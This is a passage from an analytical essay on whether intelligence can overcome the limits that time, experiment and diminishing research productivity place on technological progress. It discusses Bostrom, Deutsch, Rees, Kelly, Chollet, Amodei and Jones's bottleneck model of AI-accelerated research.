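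Whether endless effort makes success certain depends on how the chance of success changes over time. If a project has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the chance that it will still not have succeeded after 500 years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is under 1 per cent and keeps shrinking. But suppose the yearly chance halves every year because researchers try the best approaches first. The chances of 1 per cent, ½ per cent, ¼ per cent and so on add up to no more than 2 per cent, so the chance of ever succeeding stays below 2 per cent however long the project lasts. Bostrom also gives a more cautious version, in which people eventually obtain *most* of the important basic capabilities. This version is easier to defend because it can be true even if a few projects fail in this way.

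### If development stops

The conjecture applies only if research continues, and extinction would end it. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at 30 per cent, and that the astrophysicist Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century. Bostrom himself wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. Such a disaster either wipes out Earth's intelligent life or permanently destroys most of its potential. He admits that these figures may be too pessimistic, since scholars who see little danger are less likely to write books about it.

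Collapse is less final, since every past collapse was local and Bostrom finds it hard to think of a collapse that humans would survive but never recover from. A cycle of collapse and recovery could keep technology from advancing for ever only if its cause always brought down advanced civilisations without ever killing everyone. If each round has some chance of ending in a breakthrough or in extinction, and that chance does not shrink quickly towards zero, the cycle will eventually end.

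People could also decide to stop. The decision would have to cover every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom thinks this unlikely, though he allows that a very stable political system with powerful surveillance might achieve it.

Because of these dangers, speed matters even if the conjecture is true. Leslie's figure corresponds to an extinction risk of about 0.07 per cent a year. A technology with the same yearly chance of being developed has only an even chance of arriving before extinction. If greater intelligence made success ten times as likely each year and left the danger unchanged, the odds of developing it in time would improve to ten to one. But greater intelligence might also increase the danger, since Bostrom lists superintelligent machines among the possible causes of extinction.

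### Deutsch's argument from the laws of nature

David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that every physical transformation anyone might attempt, in a given time and with given resources, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. His argument against a third category has five steps.

1. Suppose that the laws of nature allow some transformation, but that nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew.
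2. The failure of every attempt would then be a regularity in nature, like the failure of every perpetual motion machine.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation would be a law of nature, or a consequence of one, that rules the transformation out.
5. This contradicts the supposition, so there is no such transformation.

The physicist Howard Barnum (2012), in a review with the same title as the book, calls Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping". Even if all five steps hold, they show only that the right knowledge could exist, not that anyone can find it. For example, no law of nature forbids opening the forty-dial padlock when its dials give no clue, and the knowledge needed is just forty digits, but nobody could find them by trying codes in any realistic time.

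Deutsch therefore needs a further claim, that people can create whatever knowledge they lack. In an exchange with the science journalist John Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he attributes all evils to a lack of knowledge and says that reason and science can supply it, and that only the laws of physics can prevent its creation. His argument depends mostly on this claim, and the five steps give it little support.

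In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) defines "possible" more precisely. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a factory, a catalyst or a living cell. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or how well the constructor could retain its ability to perform it again. The task's description must include the energy it uses and the waste it leaves, so a machine that runs on a hidden battery doesn't count as perpetual motion.

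Deutsch also guesses at a composition principle, under which a network of possible tasks is itself a possible task if the output of each task is a suitable input for the next. This is close to a formal version of Bostrom's point about feasible steps. But a possible task may still never happen. Deutsch notes that random jostling does assemble loose car parts into a car at a very low rate, but the parts rust much faster, so a car is overwhelmingly unlikely to appear without a factory.

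According to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, Deutsch's claim is that the laws of physics are the only barriers to solving problems. The essay is responding to a common complaint that the claim is just the truism that if we know how to solve a problem, then we know how to solve it. The response is fair, because people have believed in other barriers. Deutsch (2007), in *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, gives the example of the belief that nature always offsets human success with some hidden harm, which he calls a "dark, neo-religious fantasy".

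The claim has content, but it is very hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on missing knowledge. *The Beginning of Infinity* gives the example of a simple fusion reactor, which is beyond present technology although physicists are confident that no law forbids it. If engineers fail to build one for another 500 years, Deutsch can say that they have not yet learned how. He recommends this attitude because people who think they just haven't found the solution yet have a reason to keep looking. That may be good advice, but it isn't evidence that they can find the solution.

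### Truths beyond human minds

In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, an essay named after the idea it rejects, Rees (2014) suggests that understanding some aspects of reality may require a "post-human intellect", just as Euclidean geometry is beyond other primates. Philosophers call it cognitive closure when a certain kind of mind cannot form the concepts needed to understand a truth, however long it works.

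Rees reasons that the human brain evolved to cope with life on the savannah and has barely changed since. In a later essay, republished by Confluence as *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, he expects complexity to hinder understanding before size does. For example, simple equations describe a black hole exactly, while doctors have made little progress in treating the common cold. He thinks, on what he calls a hunch, that the first limits might appear when people try to understand their own brains, or when the mathematics of space and time becomes too hard.

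Horgan is more pessimistic. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he argues that science has already met such limits, since physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense to them. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, he repeats his prediction that superintelligent machines would be as baffled by their own existence as humans are. He also accuses Deutsch of contradicting himself by wanting science to solve the deepest mysteries yet never run out of them. But these aims are compatible, just as counting can reach any whole number without ever running out of numbers.

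Deutsch replies to Rees that accepting truths nobody can understand is like explaining the weather by the whims of gods, presumably because either explanation could be given for any unsolved puzzle. He also argues that human reason is universal. In Rees's summary, Deutsch holds that any process is computable in principle. A person with enough time and paper could then work through any explanation step by step. If so, a superintelligence would differ from a human only in speed and memory, and people can already extend both with computers.

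Rees answers that computing something is not the same as grasping it, and gives the Mandelbrot set as an example. The rule for drawing it takes a few lines: start from zero, repeatedly square the result and add a fixed number, and mark that number if the results stay bounded. A modest computer can plot the shape, but nobody could picture its endless detail from the rule alone.

Rees is right about the picture, but people can do a great deal without one. Horgan's own example is quantum mechanics, which makes no sense to physicists, yet engineers used it to make lasers and semiconductors. A practical limit depends more on whether people can find the rule. A mind that can follow every explanation could in principle find the right one by going through them all. But there are about 10³⁰¹ possible explanations that take 1,000 bits to write down, so humans might be unable in practice to find a truth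 that they could find in principle.

The evolutionary argument has a weakness too. Natural selection did not prepare the brain to understand atoms or galaxies, yet people have learned a lot about both. Deutsch reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins attributes this to luck, which is unlikely to last. Universal reason would explain the same success without luck. But the successes are a biased sample, since textbooks are full of questions that humans were able to answer. And no one can give an example of a truth beyond human understanding, because stating it clearly would mean understanding at least part of it. The evidence therefore does not settle whether such truths exist.

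If Deutsch is right, greater intelligence only saves time, and people with notebooks, computers and enough centuries would reach the same results. If Rees is right, some limits will last until a better mind exists, however long people work on them. Bostrom's conjecture could still be true in that case, because people might build such a mind. If Horgan is right, even that mind would fail to solve the deepest riddles, though it is hard to name a practical limit that depends on knowing why there is something rather than nothing.

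### How much effort steady progress takes

Time and effort also have a price, and the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure how it has changed. They began with an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in something measurable, such as crop yields. The effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the average income of university-educated men, which gives the number of skilled people the money could hire. Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers sustain a steady growth rate forever.

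The best-known test in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. Over the same period the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Other ways of counting research spending across the industry gave factors from 8 to 26. The paper also reports declines in most of the other fields it covers.

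| Field | Period | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Average change per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | 41 | about −5% | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 52 | −9.9% | 7 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 12 | −6.1% | 11 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | none (it rose) | +1.3% | – |
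| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 5 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Years of life saved per clinical trial, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 23 | −10.1% | 7 |
| Years of life saved per clinical trial, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 25 | −7.2% | 10 |

The decline was not always steady. In cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell, so a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

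Bloom and colleagues compare these results with a model in which

growth rate = *αS* / *A*^*β*

where *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the number of researchers, *α* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly progress gets harder. They estimate *β* at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy. It follows from the equation that the total research needed to reach a level *A* grows roughly as *A*^*β*. To double the density of chips, the industry has to raise its total research to date by about 15 per cent. To double the productivity of the whole economy, the country has to raise its total more than tenfold.

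As difficulty rises in the model, a constant number of researchers makes progress more and more slowly but never stops. However, the economists chose a formula with no upper limit, and a field approaching a real limit could have produced similar figures so far. Their results are therefore strong evidence that progress takes increasing effort and weak evidence about whether it can continue forever.

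The results also depend on the unit used to measure progress. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so the last doubling added about a million times as many transistors as the first. Productivity rose enormously when measured in transistors added per researcher. Bloom and colleagues used percentages because economic growth is a percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

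The main objection, made by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, is that Bloom and colleagues inferred ideas from growth instead of counting them. Growth also depends on regulation, competition and much else. Fort and colleagues matched patents to every US private firm with employees from 1977 to 2021, and studied separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

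They found that patents per dollar of research had risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 per cent could expect about 2.6 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s it could expect about 4.8 per cent more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth had not weakened either, but the growth that patents do not account for had declined. Patents per research dollar did fall among publicly listed companies, which Bloom and colleagues used for their firm-level estimates.

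Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some of the ideas that matter, and that the others may be getting harder to find. Their results weaken the claim that research in general is becoming less productive. They do less to weaken the findings on chips and crops, where Bloom and colleagues measured the improvement directly.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) raise a different doubt about whether research inside firms is losing 8 to 10 per cent of its productivity every year. If it were, managers would have noticed and cut their budgets, but they have spent more. Using census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s. They think that innovations now become obsolete sooner because rivals replace them. Their example is VisiCalc, a 1979 spreadsheet program that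 soon had more than 18 competitors and lost its lead to Lotus after 1983. Such rivalry may reconcile the two sets of findings, because a firm can earn more by taking customers from a rival while the economy as a whole gains little.

Evidence from citations points towards a slowdown, but it is no less disputed. The CD index measures whether later authors cite a paper alone or together with the older work it drew on, and a paper that makes that older work unnecessary gets a high score. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites a finding that the average score fell by about 90 per cent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by about 80 per cent for patents between 1980 and 2010. It also lists several critics of the index. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such studies, includes an earlier analysis of 2.9 million US patents that also found a decline.

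Even a real decline would not necessarily mean that the easy discoveries are gone. *Below the Surface* cites evidence that small teams tend to overturn ideas while large teams develop existing ones, and teams have been growing. If larger teams are causing the decline, better organisation could reverse some of it without any gain in intelligence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five ways of measuring research productivity and notes that they do not rise and fall together.

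The essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and that progress has sped up over the long run of history. Part of that improvement came from putting more people to work on research, which cannot continue indefinitely. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth constant. If 1 per cent of a workforce of fixed size did research today, doubling that share every 13 years would make every worker a researcher in less than 90 years.

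## Can intelligence take the place of time, work and experiment?

A country cannot keep doubling its number of researchers, but it could sustain its growth if more intelligent minds learned more from each year of work and each experiment. How much more they could learn depends on how inefficiently people reason now.

### Learning more from the same evidence

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record each change as a one or a zero. After seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. The grid is a still picture of another universe. When the second picture arrives ten years later, physicists have already worked out that the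 first may show objects in a space of five dimensions. The second picture shows that the objects move. The physicists correct their laws of motion after the third, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not favour that theory over others.

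Yudkowsky agrees that evidence limits what anyone can deduce. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, rules out on average at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. It therefore takes at least ten bits to find the right theory among 1,000 equally likely ones, and at least twenty among a million. The first picture in the story has over four million bits, far more than either search requires. To reach this limit, a reasoner would have to consider every theory that a computer program can express, give more weight to shorter programs, and drop each theory that the evidence contradicts. This ideal method, called Solomonoff induction, would take infinite computing power.

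But most of the bits in a picture of an apple have nothing to do with gravity. A computational physicist who writes as titotal points out that the 2,001st frame of a fall adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The attraction between two apples is also too weak for the camera to pick up. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but for two 100-gram apples half a metre apart the force is less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each apple would drift about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is some ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which does not affect the argument.) The video would show two apples falling side by side with no visible attraction between them, which would count as evidence against Newton's law to anyone who did not know there was a planet underneath.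 To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicately hung rod and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers did it by measuring a shift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and a bend in starlight of about a two-thousandth of a degree as it passes the Sun.

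A more modest version of Yudkowsky's claim holds up better. *SEQ RERUN: That Alien Message*, a short summary on LessWrong, mentions only principles like Galileo's, that a falling body covers a distance proportional to the square of the time. If the apple is at heights *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ in three frames taken Δ*t* apart, its acceleration is

(*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁) / Δ*t*²

and a fourth frame gives a second value, which shows whether the acceleration is constant. General relativity is different because a vast number of other theories fit the same frames equally well. titotal illustrates this with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and then reveals that both came from computer animations whose code contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

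Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that people who are unsure whether a theory is true can often build for both possibilities. American engineers did so in 1977 with a satellite that tested clocks for GPS. Relativity implied that the clock would gain about 38 millionths of a second a day in orbit, but some people on the project doubted this, so the satellite carried a correction that controllers could switch on. They left it off for about twenty days, saw the clock gain almost exactly the predicted amount, and switched it on. This approach works well with two theories but would be hopeless with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the need for data may slow an AI down, but they think it would do so much less than people tend to assume.

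### Thinking faster

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that brains are far slower than physics allows. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they compare a transistor's billion switches a second with a neuron's hundred firings, and suppose that it takes 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing, which they consider generous to the brain. A machine would then think

10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

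times as fast as a person. It would also need no sleep, and could copy itself and share what each copy had learned.

Other writers think physics leaves less room for improvement. Scientific American's article *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that larger or faster brains would soon run into limits, but it traces them to the noisy chemistry of neurons, which chips do not share. *Brain Efficiency* considers the possibility that the brain is already close to the practical limit on computation per unit of energy. In that case, computer hardware would have little efficiency left to gain once it matched the brain, and AI would improve more slowly after that. This argument is mainly about the energy needed to run a fast mind, and it does not show that one could not be built.

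The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, once claimed that even humans could probably solve the difficulties in question if they had "hundreds of years to think about it". A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do 300 years of thinking in eleven days, but a six-month experiment would seem to it to last 5,000 years. People who had 300 years would run experiments as well as think, and the fast mind could not fit three centuries of experiments into eleven days.

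### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 essay on the blog The Technium, Kelly quoted the Institute's remark and said it revealed the mistake of expecting intelligence alone to solve problems. He imagined an AI smarter than any human appearing on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly mainly argues that science needs facts nobody has collected yet. No mind could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Collecting more takes time, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Particle physicists have to build enormous machines, and Kelly wrote that without a collider they would learn nothing new even if they were a thousand times smarter.

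Kelly expected people to answer that an AI could simulate the cell or the particle. But they would have to check the simulation against a real cell or particle, which takes as long as the real process does. In 2017 he added that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

Kelly's conclusion is milder than his tone suggests. He expects AI to speed up discovery significantly and to ask questions no human would ask, and denies only that the results would be instant. But his claim about colliders goes too far. Physicists had been splitting uranium for four years before anyone recognised fission in the data, and better thinkers could have learned something new from those experiments without new equipment.

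In *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, applies a similar argument to AI itself. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. Learning more from each example would not help, because in most cases the relevant data does not exist. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson's reply that "the market economy will find a way". It may, but companies that pay for the missing data are buying work and experience, which Kelly said intelligence could not replace.

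### Getting more from each experiment

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, begins with examples of ideas that came later than they could have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first one on record flew in 1783. Greek craftsmen built a device of about 30 bronze gears to show the positions of the planets around 100 BC, and nobody made anything as complex again for more than 1,400 years. The balloon is the better example because it needed only cloth, fire and the idea.

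*Think Twice* also gives a much weaker example, in which half of the people in one study recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. It suggests that scientific breakthroughs might likewise need less information than people suppose. But those people had seen Napoleon's portrait many times, so they only needed enough detail to pick out his face among those they remembered. The picture would have taught very little about him to someone who had never seen his portrait.

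The reply to Kelly's point about time is that experimenters can work faster and on a smaller scale, run many tests at once, and choose better tests.

Making an experiment smaller sometimes makes it quicker. *Think Twice* suggests replacing weights dropped from a tower with a speck of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. The time an object takes to fall is proportional to the square root of the height, so a drop a million times shorter takes a thousandth of the time. Human cells, however, take about a day to divide in a dish of any size.

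*Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemicals at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A warehouse full of such machines could produce hundreds of millions of results in one batch, but the batch would still take as long as a single test.

Choosing experiments well can save a lot of work. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 substances in a plant kills a certain bacterium. Someone who tests them one at a time may need 999 tests. A cleverer person numbers the substances from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and makes ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every substance whose first digit is 1, the second contains every substance whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacteria, that digit of the effective substance's number is 1, and otherwise it is 0, so the ten results identify the substance. No plan can guarantee an answer from nine tests,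 because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 combinations. The method fails if several substances work or if they interfere with each other. It needs no new equipment, and all ten tests can run on the same night. But if the bacteria take a night to grow, even the cleverest person has to wait that long for the answer.

Kelly is right that simulations leave things out, but this often does no harm. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second without modelling every rock on the Moon. It is hard to know what a model can safely leave out, and people usually find out by comparing the model with the world. *Think Twice* accepts that real experiments would have to confirm each model, after which a fast mind could run it at its own speed. That would save a lot of time wherever a model applies to many problems. But *Think Twice* also suggests that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds,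 and thinking that fast would not shorten a wait of months for experimental results.

### Is human intelligence near its best?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, doubts that there is much room for better reasoning. His earlier essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible prompted *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. In more recent posts, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on the blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. The ratio measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into understanding that it can apply elsewhere. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further polishing changes little once the ball is almost round. He thinks machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect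 memory, but that people can get most of these from tools.

In the plant example, the best possible plan takes ten tests. Someone who needs twelve is 83 per cent efficient, so a perfect mind could save only two tests. Testing the substances one by one takes about 500 tests on average, which is 2 per cent efficient, and a perfect mind would need only a fiftieth as many. Chollet thinks human intelligence is fairly close to its bound, while Yudkowsky thinks it is a very long way off. They agree that a bound exists, but nobody has measured how far from it scientists usually are.

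Even if intelligence has a maximum, it could be far above the human level. In 2017 Kelly asked why humans could not already be at the maximum, given that everything else in physics seems to be finite. Yudkowsky notes that a supernova's power is also finite, yet a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.

One of Alex Towell's two objections to Chollet in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* relies on the "no free lunch" theorems. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well, so a mind can be close to the best only for a particular range of problems. Evolution fitted human minds to tasks such as tracking a few companions or planning a few steps with a tool, and they may be poor at other kinds of problems. This is a fair warning about the word "optimum", but it does not show that humans are bad at science, because the real world is not an average over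 all possible worlds.

Towell's other objection is that a notebook adds storage but does not help anyone think about more things at once. People can hold about seven items in mind, so they may never notice a pattern that appears only when hundreds of variables are considered together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. Biologists could not do this reliably despite decades of work with supercomputers. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself a tool people built. It also learned from well over 100,000 protein structures laboratories had measured over about fifty years. Its success therefore supports both Towell's point that people can miss a lot in data they already have and Kelly's point that people need to collect the data.

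Smith thinks people may be near the limit at some things, such as choosing a restaurant. He also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not forecast elections much better than trained people, because the results depend too much on chance. But he argues that machines could bring huge gains even if they never reasoned better than humans, because companies can copy them as often as they can afford to. Sensors and AI could also pick up the small tricks that workers use but can't explain. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. In the terms used here, most of these gains come from cheaper effort.

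Smith suggests that some regularities are too complex for a person to grasp or explain but simple enough for a machine to use. He calls them "cloud laws" and cites human language, which AI models learned even though linguists never reduced it to simple rules. If medicine or economics has many such laws, which is so far only a guess, Chollet is wrong to think that people with ordinary tools could keep up.

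### What makes extra intelligence useless

Amodei borrows the term "marginal returns" from economics to describe how much extra progress a little more intelligence brings when everything else stays fixed. The five limiting factors he lists, discussed earlier, can bring these returns close to zero, though there may be a way around most of them.

| Factor | Why more thought may not help | A possible way round |
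|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, machines and people respond at their own pace | Find a quicker experiment that answers the same question |
| Need for data | The facts that would decide the question are missing | Design better instruments |
| Intrinsic complexity | Some systems are too chaotic to predict much further ahead | None in general |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people | Improve clinical trials, or make them less necessary |
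| Physical laws | Nobody can exceed the speed of light or unstir a pudding | None |

Amodei estimates that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He reasons that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that with much more talent, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. His evidence is that a few people make many of these discoveries, often on small budgets and years after they first became possible. This suggests that skill matters, but it could also mean that scientists with one success get the best students and laboratories for the next.

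Amodei is very sceptical that biologists could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If a project needs *r* successive rounds of experiment, each taking time *t*, it cannot finish in less than *r* × *t*. Adding laboratories changes neither *r* nor *t*. A better mind can reduce *r* by choosing experiments well, and can sometimes reduce *t* by finding a quicker test. The next section gives a more formal model of such bottlenecks. Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that helps to build better AI. He thinks this will probably happen but matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit what smarter machines can do.

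Amodei's claim that intelligence eventually finds ways round most obstacles is harder to assess, because he gives no deadline. Microscope makers got round Abbe's limit without removing it, but 121 years passed between Abbe's formula and Hell's proposal for doing so. Better minds might have found Hell's method much sooner, though it also needed lasers, which nobody had before 1960.

### A drug for a slow disease

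Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody takes a particular technology and estimates how long a superintelligence would need to develop it. A drug for Alzheimer's disease is a good test because the disease develops over many years. The times in this table are rough, and the column for a far better mind is deliberately optimistic.

| Step | Time now | What thought can do | Time with a far better mind |
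|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target in the body and design a molecule | 4 years | Shorten it | 1 month |
| Test versions on cells, in rounds of two months | 1 year (six rounds) | Shorten it, with fewer rounds | 4 months (two rounds) |
| Test on animals | 18 months | Avoid it, if cell tests predict human reactions well enough | None |
| Test for safety in volunteers | 1 year | Almost nothing | 1 year |
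| Recruit patients | 2 years | Shorten it, with better planning | 6 months |
| Treat the patients and watch them | 18 months | Almost nothing | 18 months |
| Analyse the results and get approval | 1 year | Shorten it | 3 months |
| Total | 12 years | | 3 years 8 months |

The most doubtful entry is the one month for finding a target. It assumes that existing data are enough to identify the cause of the disease. Amodei believes biologists still need better tools to measure what goes wrong in the brain, and building and using those tools would add time.

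Even on these assumptions, researchers spend 30 of the remaining 44 months waiting while people take the drug. A more effective drug could shorten that wait. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because most drugs barely work. Drugs that work very well are approved much faster. He says the COVID vaccines, for example, took nine months and arguably should have taken two.

A more effective drug can be tested with fewer patients or in less time, as the trial of lecanemab, which US regulators approved in 2023, shows. It followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of symptoms, patients on a placebo got worse by 1.66 points and those on the drug by 1.21, a difference of 0.45. A drug that stopped the decline completely would make a difference of 1.66 points, 3.7 times as large. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the difference,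 so about 130 would be enough. Alternatively, the researchers could keep all 1,795 and stop sooner. If patients decline steadily and their results vary as much as before, the difference would reach 0.45 points in about five months. So greater intelligence could shorten a trial whose length seemed fixed, but only if such a drug exists.

A trial of a few months cannot show what a drug does over decades. Following 30,000 people for one year gives as many person-years as following 1,000 people for thirty, so it is just as good for detecting a harm that occurs at a steady rate, but it cannot detect one that takes twenty years to appear.

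Prevention is the hardest case. If people start taking a drug at 60 to avoid an illness that usually begins at 75, a direct test takes about fifteen years. The obvious way to shorten the test is to use a marker, something in the blood or in a brain scan that changes early and predicts who will fall ill. Amodei thinks reliable markers may be the most important thing missing from research on ageing. A clever enough mind might find one in frozen blood samples from older studies, since enough years have already passed to see which of those patients fell ill.

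A marker that predicts illness may not show whether a treatment works. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict an early death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. In a trial of 1,498 patients published in 1991, 63 of those taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. The drugs killed patients even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. With a better understanding of the heart, doctors might have foreseen this. The direct way to check a marker of Alzheimer's takes 15 years, because it involves giving people a drug that improves the marker at 60 and seeing who is ill at 75.

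## How much faster would progress be with unlimited intelligence?

In the Alzheimer's example, a mind that needed hardly any time to think cut twelve years of work to three years and eight months, so the drug arrived only about 3.3 times as fast. The economist Benjamin Jones makes a similar calculation for research in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides research into many tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. Machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. The effect of better machines depends on the share of tasks they do, how productive they are at them, and how far a slow task holds back all the others.

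### Averages and bottlenecks

The last of these comes down to the choice of an average. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and output on each is 1. A new machine then raises output on one of them to 100. The ordinary average of 1 and 100 is 50.5. The geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is 10. The harmonic average is

2 / (1/1 + 1/100) = 1.98

If the machine became infinitely productive, the first two averages would become infinite too, but the harmonic average would rise only to 2. In a talk the San Francisco Fed published as *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Jones said that "bottlenecks kill infinities".

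Computer engineers know the harmonic case as Amdahl's law. If a program spends a fraction *p* of its time on work that a better chip does *s* times as fast, the whole program runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. When *p* is 0.9, even an infinitely fast chip makes the program only ten times as fast, because the other tenth takes as long as before.

Jones puts all these averages into one formula:

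rate of progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where *r* is the output on a task and θ measures the strength of the bottlenecks. Setting θ = 1 gives the ordinary average, θ close to 0 gives the geometric average, and θ = −1 gives the harmonic average. As θ falls further, the worst task matters more and more, until it alone sets the pace.

### The ceilings in Jones's model

Jones imagines a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. In his main example, θ is −1 and a third of the budget goes to machines and other non-labour inputs, roughly the share in US statistics. What happens if those machines become infinitely productive?

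Progress speeds up for two reasons. When θ = −1 and the laboratory has divided its money well, the machine tasks cause a third of the delay as well as a third of the cost. Removing that delay makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The machine tasks also become free, so the laboratory can spend 1.5 times as much on the human tasks. Together these give

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

and that is the most that perfect machines can do if people keep the tasks they have now.

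In general, let *f* be the fraction of present spending that goes on tasks where nothing improves. If everything else becomes infinitely productive, the ceiling is (1/*f*)². The other cases follow from this:

- AI does only half of the machine tasks, and telescopes, buildings and chemicals stay as they are. Then *f* = 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and the ceiling is (6/5)² = 1.44.
- All machines become infinitely productive, and AI also takes over 25 per cent of the human tasks. Then *f* = 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the ceiling is 2² = 4.
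- The same happens, but AI takes over 90 per cent of the human tasks. Then *f* = 0.1 × 2/3 = 1/15, and the ceiling is 15² = 225.

The last figure is generous because it requires perfect telescopes and centrifuges as well as perfect AI. If half of the machine spending goes to equipment that AI cannot improve, *f* rises to 1/15 + 1/6 = 7/30 and the ceiling drops from 225 to about 18.

For other strengths of bottleneck, the exponent 2 becomes 1 − 1/θ.

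| What becomes infinitely productive | *f* | Ceiling if θ = −2 | Ceiling if θ = −1 | Ceiling if θ = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.3 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 58 | 225 | 3,375 |

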